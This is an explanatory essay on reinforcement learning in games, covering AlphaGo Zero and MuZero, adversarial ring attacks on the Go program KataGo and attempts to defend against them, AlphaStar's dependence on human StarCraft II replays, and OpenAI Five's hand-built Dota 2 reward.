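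Satinder Singh, who later co-wrote *Reward is enough*, wrote in a commentary quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) that systems based on RL "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise". This is clearly true in Go. How far it applies beyond Go depends on what DeepMind supplied in place of human expertise.

### What DeepMind still supplied

AlphaZero fits the first and strictest meaning of "alone". It learned without human games, a shaped reward or a designed curriculum. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge built into it: the rules, a network structure matched to the board's grid, a limit on the length of games, and the typical number of legal moves, used to set the amount of random noise.

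The rules also give the search a perfect simulator. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, so a 200-move game involved about 320,000 simulated lines of play. Each one required the program to set up an exact position, try a move and see exactly what followed, with no harm done if the move was bad. A surgeon or a general cannot test decisions this way. The players also see the whole board, so the search can start from the actual position, which it could not do in Stratego or Generals.io. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner beyond dispute.

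Search also accounts for much of AlphaGo Zero's strength during a match. With search, its Elo rating was 5,185. When it played the network's top-ranked move without search, its rating was 3,055, a little below that of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui. If the Elo formula holds over a gap this wide, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. The network had learned a great deal from self-play, but it needed search to play at a superhuman level.

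MuZero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2020, searches without using the rules of the game. One learned function converts the position into a list of numbers, and a second predicts how that list will change after a move and what reward will follow. The search looks ahead through these predictions instead of through real positions. DeepMind trained the model only to predict rewards, values and move probabilities, so it never had to reconstruct the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go, and the same algorithm set records on Atari video games, where it had no simulator to search with.

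This makes the method usable where the rules are unknown, but not where it is hard to get enough practice. MuZero learned its own model for looking ahead, but it still played millions of games in an exact copy of the real game, which supplied the legal moves in the current position and the final result.

### A trick that beats superhuman Go programs

Through self-play, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use and came to prefer new variants it found. But it was late to understand ladders, zigzag chases across the board that human beginners learn in their first lessons. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reviews earlier work on why strong programs can have such gaps. Zhou and Riis argued that these programs may become champions without becoming experts, because they can beat the opponents they meet without playing perfectly. Trudeau and Bowling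 pointed out that self-play games all begin from the opening position, so the network gets less practice in positions deep in the game.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns much as AlphaZero does, with some hand-designed inputs to speed up training. The researchers trained an attacker from random parameters against a frozen copy of KataGo, and the attacker's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Their first attacker got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and lose on points. A simple rule about when to pass fixed this, so they repeated the attack on the corrected program.

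The second attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo does not detect the threat in time. The attacker won over 97 per cent of games when KataGo used enough search to play at a superhuman level, and 72 per cent when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move. Training the attacker took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

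The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but amateurs easily beat the attacker. This is the rock-paper-scissors pattern again, which some researchers had expected to fade in Go as players improved. Self-play had made KataGo very hard for good players to beat, which is a much weaker property than being close to a Nash equilibrium.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, one of Wang's co-authors and a strong amateur, learned it from the attacker's games and beat KataGo without a computer's help, with KataGo set to 100,000 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues report that human experts can also use it to beat several other superhuman programs consistently. The weakness was hard to discover, but once it was known, a person could learn to exploit it as an ordinary piece of strategy. A computer found it after a very large number of games against a copy of the victim,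 and no human player had noticed it in years of play. In Dota 2, by contrast, human players found weaknesses in OpenAI Five by themselves.

### Can training remove the weakness?

KataGo had hardly ever seen such rings, so a little practice with them might seem enough to fix the weakness. David Wu, KataGo's creator, has a plausible explanation for it. A group of stones survives as long as it has liberties, which are empty points next to it. KataGo's convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points, so it may learn to count liberties by adding them up along a chain of stones. In a ring, the count can continue past its starting point and include the same liberties twice. Large rings are so rare in normal games that training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better method.

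Since December 2022, Wu has started a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with rings of stones. The retrained networks beat the original attacker, but the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the attacker defeated them after further training.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) followed this contest for longer. A new ring attack won 65 per cent of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 simulations per move. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, puts the attack's win rate at 27 per cent when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations, so search helped. Wu then added positions from this attack to KataGo's training. Another ring attack won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 simulations. The same team found an unrelated weakness,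 in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing because it overlooks a rule against repeating positions. The attack that exploits it won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network, though at only 512 simulations.

They also tried a more systematic defence, which made attacks less reliable and require more computing power but did not stop them. In each of nine rounds, an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo trained against it. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers. The ninth attacker, trained with about a quarter as much computing power as the defender, still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 simulations. A separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions won 81 per cent at 512 simulations but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

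Tseng and colleagues tested whether a different kind of network would help, as Wu's explanation implies. They trained a Go program around a vision transformer, in which every point on the board can exchange information directly with every other. It reached roughly top-human strength but still lost 78 per cent of games to a ring attack. They suspect that the weakness comes from self-play itself, since a program that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore positions that none of the copies would choose.

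Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes the two designs. On positions from 24 games played by the original attacker, the mixed network cut the attack's chance of success from about 70 to 24 per cent. However, they trained these networks on a million human games instead of self-play, and they did not let a new attacker adapt to them. The result suggests that network design matters, but it doesn't show whether the mixed network would resist a new attack.

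The reply is right about any one attack. Tseng's team found that defending against a fixed opponent takes little computing power. In their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. They think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program safe. But KataGo cannot generalise from a few examples. It learned to handle some rings and went on losing to others that look almost the same to a human player, whereas a novice who has heard the trick explained can defend against rings of any size and shape.

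In ordinary play the programs remain well ahead. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, but with a two-stone head start. He won the deciding game with careful territorial play. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes him as saying before the match that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

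A month later the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by playing deliberately foolish moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report on the stream, gives no game records or program versions. KataGo has trained for two years since the 2024 tests, so his remark is weak evidence about its current networks.

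Tseng and colleagues suggest training a program against a varied population of strategies, some of which might happen to form the rings that copies of KataGo avoid. DeepMind had already used such a population for StarCraft II.

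## StarCraft II: AlphaStar depended on human games

In 2019 AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II, became the first program to reach the game's highest league. Unlike AlphaZero, it began by imitating people and kept using their games throughout training. A version that DeepMind trained without any human games rated well below the easiest computer opponent built into the game.

### What the game demands

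StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game, so both players act at once instead of taking turns. Each starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, constructs buildings and trains an army. A player with no buildings left loses. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain what makes the game hard to learn. Each order combines one of several hundred action types with a selection of units, a target, and when the agent will next look at the game, which gives about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. A game lasts around ten minutes, and a building put up in the second minute may decide a battle in the eighth. Players see only the enemy units that are within sight of their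 own, so they have to scout. Strategies also beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors.

AlphaStar does not search ahead, partly because search needs a good model of the game and of what the opponent is hiding. It therefore lacks the move-by-move training targets that AlphaZero gets from its own search. Without other help, it would have to learn which of the thousands of decisions in each game were good from the game's result alone.

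### Imitation first, then reward

AlphaStar learned from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. DeepMind trained one network for each race to predict every action a player took from what the player had seen so far. It then fine-tuned the networks on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. In Protoss against Protoss games, fine-tuning raised the win rate against Elite, the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat, from 87 to 96 per cent.

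From each recording, DeepMind also extracted a summary of the player's strategy, called the statistic z. It lists the first 20 buildings and units the player made, in order, and all the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. The network received z as an extra input for most of its imitation training, so it learned to play in a specified style.

RL then started from the imitation policy. The main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, without discounting. AlphaStar learned by a form of policy gradient, with an addition that helps separate good decisions from bad ones. The addition uses the actual course of a game as long as play goes at least as well as the value function predicted. When a move turns out worse than predicted, it substitutes the value function's estimate for the rest of the game, so that a good opening isn't penalized for a blunder ten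 minutes later.

Human games influenced this stage in two more ways. The first is a KL penalty, which measures how far the agent's policy has moved from the imitation policy. In its standard form, the penalty adds up p ln(p/q) over the possible actions, where p is the imitation policy's probability and q is the agent's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the imitation policy opens with an early attack 50 per cent of the time, a second base 40 per cent and aircraft 10 per cent. If RL changes these to 55, 40 and 5 per cent, the penalty is about 0.02. If it changes them to 60, 39.9 and 0.1 per cent, the penalty is about 0.37, mostly because the agent has almost stopped using an opening that people use.

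The second is an extra reward for following a human strategy. In some games, a main agent receives the z of a randomly chosen human game and gets a larger reward the more closely it follows that z. For the opening, the measure is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into the other. If the human built A, B, C, D and the agent builds A, B, D, the distance is 1. Each of these extra rewards is active only a quarter of the time, so the agent also gets plenty of practice at playing only to win. This is reward shaping, although the human games determine which buildings are rewarded. The designers chose what z records, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this choice required knowledge of StarCraft.

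Training also used the opponent's observations, which a simulator can provide but a real opponent would not. The value function received them along with the agent's own. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained this way won 82 per cent of their games on average, compared with 22 per cent for agents whose value function received only their own observations. AlphaStar does not need the value function once training is over, so it played its matches without the opponent's observations.

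### The league

To deal with the cycles, DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league, a growing pool of opponents made up of frozen copies of the agents in training. Twelve agents trained together, four for each race. All of them started by imitating human games, and they differed mainly in which opponents they played.

Main agents, one for each race, are trained to beat every opponent. They play 35 per cent of their games against current main agents, 50 per cent against past members of the league, and 15 per cent against old main agents they can no longer beat and past exploiters they struggle to beat.

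Main exploiters, also one per race, look for weaknesses in the main agents and need not play well against other agents. When a main exploiter beats all three main agents in over 70 per cent of games, or reaches its time limit, a copy joins the league and the exploiter restarts from the imitation policy to look for new weaknesses.

League exploiters, two per race, play against all past members of the league and look for strategies that none of them can counter. Each time an exploiter adds a copy of itself to the league, it has a one-in-four chance of being reset to the imitation policy. Human play was therefore the starting point for new attacks until the end of training.

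The league favours past opponents that an agent finds hard to beat. The chance of meeting an opponent is proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the agent's win rate against it and a larger p gives the hardest opponents a greater share of games. If p = 2 and the agent beats three opponents 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time, it meets them in about 1, 28 and 71 per cent of its games. For an exploiter that keeps losing, the league uses x(1 − x) instead. With the same win rates, the shares are 18, 50 and 32 per cent, so the exploiter most often meets opponents of its own standard.

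Almost 900 players joined the league over the run. DeepMind counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles in the league that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents. Newer main agents mostly beat older ones, which was the league's purpose.

Smaller experiments measured what each part of the training contributed, in Elo points against a fixed set of test opponents. Main agents on their own reached 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Plain self-play without past opponents scored 1,519, nearly as high as the mixture that main agents use, but it led to more forgetting. Its worst win rate against its own past versions averaged 46 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for the methods that included past opponents.

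In the full training run, each of the 12 agents used 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days. That is 16,896 TPU-days in total, or about 46 years on a single chip. Each agent played in 16,000 copies of StarCraft II running at once.

### How good AlphaStar was

DeepMind tested the agents on Battle.net, the online service of the game's publisher, Blizzard. They played under anonymous accounts against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. The final agents reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, above 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The imitation policies averaged 3,699, above 84 per cent of players. (These are Blizzard's ratings, on a different scale from the Elo points above.)

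RL, combined with penalties and rewards based on human play, turned AlphaStar from a decent amateur into a Grandmaster, but did not clearly make it better than the best people it had learned from. The games used for fine-tuning had ratings above 6,200, while the three final agents averaged about 6,050. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who advised DeepMind and co-wrote the paper, had a rating of about 6,336. AlphaGo Zero, by comparison, became far stronger than any human player.

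The speed at which AlphaStar could act affects how well its rating measures strategic skill. In December 2018, an earlier version won all ten of its games against two professionals, TLO and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, although TLO was not playing his usual race. DeepMind reported that this version averaged 277 actions per minute to MaNa's 390, and attributed the wins to its decisions. DeepMind later added that the program's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. This version could also observe everything visible on the map without moving a camera. A prototype that had to move the camera lost to MaNa, though it had trained for only seven days.

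For the ladder games, DeepMind restricted AlphaStar to a camera view and 22 actions in any five seconds. DeepMind notes that one of these can count as up to three actions on the game's own counter. Even so, the Zerg agent averaged 259 actions a minute against 317 for the people in its games, and its peaks were much lower. It took about 110 milliseconds to process each observation, and it set its own interval between observations, which was about 370 milliseconds. Both tightening and loosening the action limit made agents weaker. Loosening it may have led them to spend more of their training on refining control of single units and less on learning varied strategies. Under these limits, speed does not convincingly explain AlphaStar's rating, though a computer still clicks more precisely than a person.

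The ladder games were also a weak test because opponents didn't know they were facing AlphaStar and could not study it over a series of games. Vinyals and colleagues point out that the results "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". This is a serious gap, given the exploits found against KataGo. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) reviewed the published recordings and found that AlphaStar scouted badly and lost easily to uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds gun turrets near the enemy's base early in the game.

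They then built a successor, ROA-Star, which rewards agents for scouting and adds exploiters that each practise a chosen strategy. They asked three professionals to play 20 games each against it and look for weaknesses. ROA-Star led all three at first, but its win rate fell as they learned, and it finished 10–10 against two of them and 12–8 ahead of the other. Nobody found a trick that always worked, but a rating from single games against strangers would have overstated the agent's strength against someone who had studied it.

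### The same agent without human games

Vinyals and colleagues tested how much human data contributed by adding it back one piece at a time. All the agents in the table are rated on the same scale, on which a bot that does nothing scores 0.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| RL with no human data | 149 |
| Built-in Very Easy bot | 418 |
| Built-in Elite bot | 603 |
| Imitation only, no RL | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
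| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the strategy statistic z | 1,540 |

The agent that learned from reward alone scored closer to the bot that does nothing than to the Very Easy bot. It had a lot of practice by ordinary standards, since at one decision every 370 milliseconds, its 10¹⁰ training steps amount to several million ten-minute games. An agent trained only to imitate human games, with no practice of its own, scored 787 points higher.

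In the lower half of the table, starting RL from the imitation policy without further human guidance added only 84 points. The KL penalty added 380 more, and the statistic another 140. Most of the improvement therefore came from pulling the agent back towards human play during training, not from the better start. RL was still essential, since it took the agent from 936 to 1,540, but it worked well only when human play guided it throughout.

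The test was small, with one map, one match-up (Protoss against Protoss) and only main agents. Figures in *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), calculated from DeepMind's paper, imply that each main agent in the full run trained for about 1.7 × 10¹¹ steps, 17 times as many as in this test. At the full run's speed, the test's 10¹⁰ steps would take a little over two days. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that an agent without human data would have started to improve later, for example on the tenth day.

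The test opponents also all came from training that used human data, so an agent that played effectively but unlike humans might rate poorly against them. That can hardly explain a score of 149, though, when the Very Easy bot scores 418 on the same scale.

A more important limit is that DeepMind did not replace the human games with anything else. The agent trained without them learned only from wins and losses, with no curriculum of easier tasks and no extra rewards for destroying units or gathering resources. The experiment is good evidence that RL with only a win/loss reward fails in StarCraft II at this scale, but it does not show that human games are the only remedy.

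### What the replays supplied

Vinyals and colleagues explain the failure with the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. A good air strategy requires the agent to construct the right buildings in the right order, then produce the right aircraft, then use them skillfully, over thousands of steps. Random variation almost never produces the whole sequence, and a partial attempt makes the agent play worse.

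In the combination lock, an agent learns nothing because it never sees a reward. The StarCraft agent does see rewards, but they steer it away from strategies that would win more often with practice. Suppose its ground army wins half its games, its first clumsy aircraft win one in five, and well-handled aircraft would win 70 per cent. The policy gradient makes the agent use aircraft less after each defeat, so it never gets the practice it needs to handle them well. DeepMind describes this as a vicious circle in which valid strategies look worse and worse because the agent has abandoned them. Imitation breaks the circle by providing a policy that can already handle aircraft tolerably well, and the KL penalty stops RL from discarding that skill too early.

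Other teams met the same problem even with human data. Han and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, rebuilt AlphaStar with fewer computers and 309,571 human games. Their Zerg agents had trouble learning to counter an enemy aircraft called the Mutalisk. The right counter is a unit called the Hydralisk, but to produce it a player must first upgrade the main base and then construct a special building. A person can read this in the game's instructions and confirm it in a few matches. An agent makes the crucial decision perhaps once in thousands of steps, so it can learn very little about that decision from the final result. AlphaStar's method did not solve this at Tencent's scale, and the team wrote several such rules into the training by hand.

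Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) had similar trouble in *SCC* with the reaper rush, a common early attack. Their exploiters started from an imitation policy but struggled to develop the rush when rewarded only for the game's result. Once they were also rewarded for following a human example, the exploiters became much stronger, and the main agent learned to defend against the rush.

*SCC* also suggests that a modest amount of human data may be enough. The team trained imitation policies on 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 games. With the same training settings, all three peaked at just over 70 per cent wins against the Elite bot. The largest set gave better results only after the team changed those settings, and the policy they finally used won 97 per cent. If a few thousand games are nearly enough, they may mainly provide examples of each important strategy, which RL can then improve. However,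 the experiment covered only the imitation stage, and Wang, Song and colleagues did not test whether RL would have reached the same level starting from the smallest set.

Staying close to human play also has drawbacks. When Han's team made the rewards for following human strategies permanently active, their agent kept to human openings but improved much more slowly over two days of training. RL can also find strategies that the recordings lack. SCC beat one professional with a large force of Vikings (fighter aircraft that can land and walk), a strategy people seldom use, and some players then adopted it.

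### Has anyone done it from scratch since?

As of December 2026, no published agent appears to have reached AlphaStar's level in the full game without human examples. The attempts began with *StarCraft II* (2017), which introduced the game as a test for RL and reported that standard agents trained from scratch could not beat even the easiest built-in opponent.

The strongest agents since AlphaStar have all started from recordings of human games. SCC beat two top professionals 2–0 each in June 2020. It also used a KL penalty and human strategy statistics, and had no limit on its action rate. ROA-Star began with 120,938 human games. TStarBot-X, the Tencent agent with hand-written rules, won nine of ten games against two players from Master, the league below Grandmaster. DeepMind's follow-up, *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), moved further towards human data with a benchmark for learning from a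 fixed collection of recordings, drawn from nearly five million games.

Projects with small budgets have also relied on people. Liu, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II*, simplified the game by grouping orders into macro-actions extracted from experts' games. Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Bridge*, trained agents from scratch, but with shaped rewards and on a reduced version of StarCraft II without bases, resources or hidden units. The agents control five soldiers and have to reach a beacon or defeat a small enemy group.

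A newer approach uses human knowledge but no recorded games. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave language models a description of StarCraft II, a way to send orders to it and an empty file, and let them write and test a program that plays the game. In three sessions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games against the hardest built-in opponent, which cheats. These results are impressive, but they provide little evidence about learning from scratch because the model had already been trained on a great deal of human text. Huang and Xiao also did not test the programs against people.

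The lack of success without human games is weaker evidence that they are necessary than it seems, because few researchers have had the computing power to try. Panda and colleagues cite an estimate that an effort like AlphaStar takes over a trillion steps of play, and they consider the full game impractical for most researchers. In other games, agents have done well without human games. Straka's team reached superhuman play in Generals.io, a much simpler war game. *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026) reports that a hobbyist's self-play agent won 90 per cent of games against the hardest built-in opponent in Warcraft III, an older Blizzard strategy game, though that opponent is far weaker than a good player.

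Nobody has published a StarCraft II training run on AlphaStar's scale that replaces human games with a curriculum or hand-written rewards. Such a run would settle how much learning StarCraft II depends on human games. OpenAI tried something similar in Dota 2.

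## Dota 2: OpenAI Five used no human games but a hand-built reward

While DeepMind was training AlphaStar on human replays, OpenAI was training a Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five, that never imitated human play. According to OpenAI, the agent started from random parameters, learned entirely from self-play and did not search ahead. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Its designers did supply a detailed reward, several scripts and a deliberately varied training environment.

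In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one hero, a character with special abilities who grows stronger by earning gold and experience. Streams of weak computer-controlled units, called creeps, march along three lanes towards the enemy base. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the enemy base. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings.

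*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how the agent played. It acted 7.5 times a second, so it made roughly 20,000 decisions in a game of about 45 minutes, each among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions. Five identical copies of one network with about 159 million parameters controlled the team, one per hero. The copies received nearly the same observations, plus an input that identified each copy's own hero. The observations were about 16,000 numbers from the game's programming interface, such as the position and health of every visible unit.

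The current policy played against itself in 80 per cent of training games and against older versions in the other 20 per cent, so that it would not lose the ability to beat them. The system gave each old version a score, lowered the score when the current policy beat it, and chose high-scoring versions more often. This was much simpler than AlphaStar's league because OpenAI trained no agents specifically to find weaknesses.

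### How PPO limits each update

OpenAI trained the network with PPO, the method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. For each action in the training data, PPO tries to increase this quantity:

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

Here r is the action's new probability divided by its old one. A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the value function predicted. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest endpoint. OpenAI Five used ε = 0.2, so the range was 0.8 to 1.2.

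Suppose the policy gave attacking a tower a probability of 0.20, the hero attacked, and the attack went better than expected, with A = +1. If training has since raised the probability to 0.30, r is 1.5. The unclipped product is 1.5 and the clipped one is 1.2, and PPO uses the smaller. The result would still be 1.2 at any higher probability, so this attack no longer changes the policy.

Now suppose the attack went badly, with A = −1, but its probability has still risen to 0.30, perhaps because of other examples in the same batch. The two products are −1.5 and −1.2. PPO uses the smaller, −1.5, which is unclipped, so training still lowers the probability. Clipping therefore removes the incentive for excessive changes that look like improvements, while still allowing training to correct changes that look like mistakes.

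Clipping limits the incentive to change the ratio, but the ratio itself can still leave the range, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out. In practice this is often enough. Schulman and colleagues tried several versions on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. The average was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping, because on one task training without it made the policy much worse than random.

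Nothing in PPO is specific to Dota 2. OpenAI (2019) reported that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale", although the company had expected such long games to require new algorithms. The designers built their knowledge of the game into the reward.

### A price list for good play

The official aim was to win, but a win was too distant to teach a beginner much. At the start of training, OpenAI discounted future rewards over a horizon of about one minute. At that setting, a win twenty minutes away is worth about two billionths of an immediate one. By the end the horizon was fourteen minutes, and the same win was worth about a quarter. In the meantime the agent needed rewards that came sooner, and the designers wrote a list of them. These are some of the entries:

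| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | The hero who gains it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who kills |

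The designers penalized killing an enemy because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and they wanted to reduce the total reward.

OpenAI then subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, which kept the game zero-sum. It also multiplied all rewards except the one for winning by 0.6 every ten minutes, because stronger heroes late in the game would otherwise collect most of the reward. A barracks destroyed after half an hour was therefore worth about 1.3, compared with 5 for a win.

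The remaining adjustment, which OpenAI called team spirit, set how far the heroes shared their rewards:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

If one hero earns a reward of 1 and the other four earn nothing, the average is 0.2. With τ = 0.3, the first hero gets 0.76 and each of the others gets 0.06. With τ = 1, all five get 0.2. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training so that the heroes could learn individual skills before learning to make sacrifices for the team.

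Berner and colleagues wrote the reward list once, from their own familiarity with the game, and changed it only slightly afterwards. It didn't require expert tuning, but it contained a good deal of guidance about what matters in Dota 2. It was also an imperfect substitute for winning. While debugging, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero raised its win rate against the unaltered version to about 55 per cent. The team believes training had missed this improvement because the shaped reward stayed about the same.

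### What happened with winning as the only reward

OpenAI also ran a small experiment that rewarded the agent only for the final result. The team lengthened the horizon to one hour so that the result would count from the beginning of the game.

OpenAI measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating that gives random play a score of 0 and on which a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80 per cent of games. The agent trained without the shaped reward reached 155. OpenAI's hand-written program, which could defeat beginners but not experienced amateurs, scored about 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG scored 254. The agent without the shaped reward played the opening poorly but learned to coordinate fights towards the end of the game. It needed far more practice than an agent with the shaped reward to reach the same level.

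This result is much better than AlphaStar's without human games, which rated below the easiest built-in opponent. Dota 2 may be more forgiving, because creeps attack the enemy base whatever the heroes do, and in OpenAI's version a script bought the heroes' equipment. Even an unskilled team therefore became stronger and could win by chance. Still, 155 is far below 254. The experiment shows that the shaped reward was not necessary for learning to play, but leaves open whether it was necessary for beating professionals. OpenAI never published a full-scale run without it.

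### Scripts, missing heroes and altered games

Scripts, rather than the network, always decided which abilities a hero improved, which items it bought, which items it kept ready for use, and where the team's item courier went. Berner and colleagues think the agent would eventually have played better without these scripts, but saw no need to remove them once it was winning.

Buying items is a large part of Dota 2 strategy, and a good purchase may not help until many minutes later. AlphaStar's designers used statistics from human games to guide its build orders, so both teams supplied human knowledge for slow economic decisions, which are the hardest to learn from a game's final result. In a Reddit question-and-answer session in April 2019, colleagues of the OpenAI team member who posts as nadipity said that experiments with learned purchases had been promising but that they had run out of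 time. The agent had also learned to swap items about as well as the script, but the team went back to the script when training became unstable.

OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and its matches excluded items that let a player control several units at once. Expanding the pool to 80 heroes slowed early training by only about 20 per cent. But when OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, the agent's play with the new heroes reached roughly the level of the top 5 per cent of players and did not get to professional standard in time for the match with OG. The small pool also allowed a program to choose heroes by looking up the agent's predicted chance of winning for all 4.9 million pairings of teams. Irpan (2019), in *OpenAI Finals*, notes that this method would not work with the full pool.

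The designers also altered the training games to help with exploration. Roshan, a powerful monster on the map, killed the early agents whenever they approached it. By the time they were strong enough to beat it, they had learned to stay away. The same problem kept DeepMind's StarCraft agent from learning to use aircraft. OpenAI gave Roshan a random amount of health in each game, so that even weak agents sometimes killed it and learned that it was worth attacking. Voss reports that the hobbyist's Warcraft III project used a related aid, repeatedly adjusting the built-in opponent's income so that the agent won about half its games.

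Other changes varied the heroes' starting strength, the teams and the items. When it added random items, the system used records of what people usually buy for each hero. Berner and colleagues say this was the only use of data from human games.

### Twenty operations and a rerun

The agent also had to change during training, because Dota 2's publisher kept updating the game and OpenAI kept adding observations, actions and items. Starting again each time would have been too expensive, so the team modified the trained network by hand, a procedure it called surgery, more than twenty times in ten months. When engineers enlarged the network, they set certain new connections to zero or to small random values so that it played almost exactly as before. It then learned to use the extra capacity through further training.

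OpenAI Five's skill might have depended on a lucky sequence of these human interventions. To test this, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from random parameters in May 2019, using the final environment and network from the start. After two months and about a fifth of the original computing power, Rerun was winning over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five, and it was still improving when the team stopped training.

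Surgery was therefore a convenience for the engineers, and it seems to have held the original agent back. But Rerun used the reward, scripts and settings that OpenAI had worked out over the previous ten months. The team also had to ban the Divine Rapier, an expensive item that a hero drops on dying, because the new agents got worse as they began to use it. Their skill resumed rising only after the ban.

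### The champions and the public

OpenAI Five lost both its games against professionals at The International, the Dota 2 world championship, in August 2018. OpenAI wrote in *The International 2018 Results* that the agent needed more training, bug fixes and the removal of its last scripts. The scripts largely stayed, but the agent got eight times as much training. Between October and February it won all ten of its private games against three professional teams, and on April 13, 2019 it beat OG in two games, which lasted 38 and 21 minutes.

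Irpan points out that OG ranked only about eleventh in the world by then, though he doubts a stronger team would have done better for long, given OpenAI Five's other wins. Reaction time gave OpenAI Five at most a modest advantage. It responded in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a typical person in a laboratory, but it also saw all the available information at once and was never surprised the way a person is.

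Two games cannot show whether an agent has exploitable weaknesses, so OpenAI let the public play against it from April 18 to 21. The agent won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4 per cent. OpenAI counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins, including some that people left as soon as they saw an unfavourable selection of heroes. Excluding all abandoned games lowers the win rate only slightly, to about 99.0 per cent (4,075 of 4,117). The strength of the opposition matters more, because anyone could sign up. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that most of the 115 players who beat the agent held the game's highest rank.

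OpenAI Five lost 42 games to 29 teams, and one of those teams won ten of the games. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes that team's method. The players spread out across the lanes and avoided large fights. They killed the enemy's creeps before the creeps could reach their base, because buildings are much harder to damage when no creeps are attacking. They used invisibility to attack buildings and escape, and they bought items suited to destroying the ancient, which the agent was slow to defend.

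OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group fights and trained only against versions of itself, which presumably fought in much the same way. Opponents who avoided fighting may have been as unfamiliar to it as rings of stones were to KataGo. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats hand-written bots. That seems fair, since only one team beat it many times. But he also called the scripted parts a clear weakness that more training would not fix.

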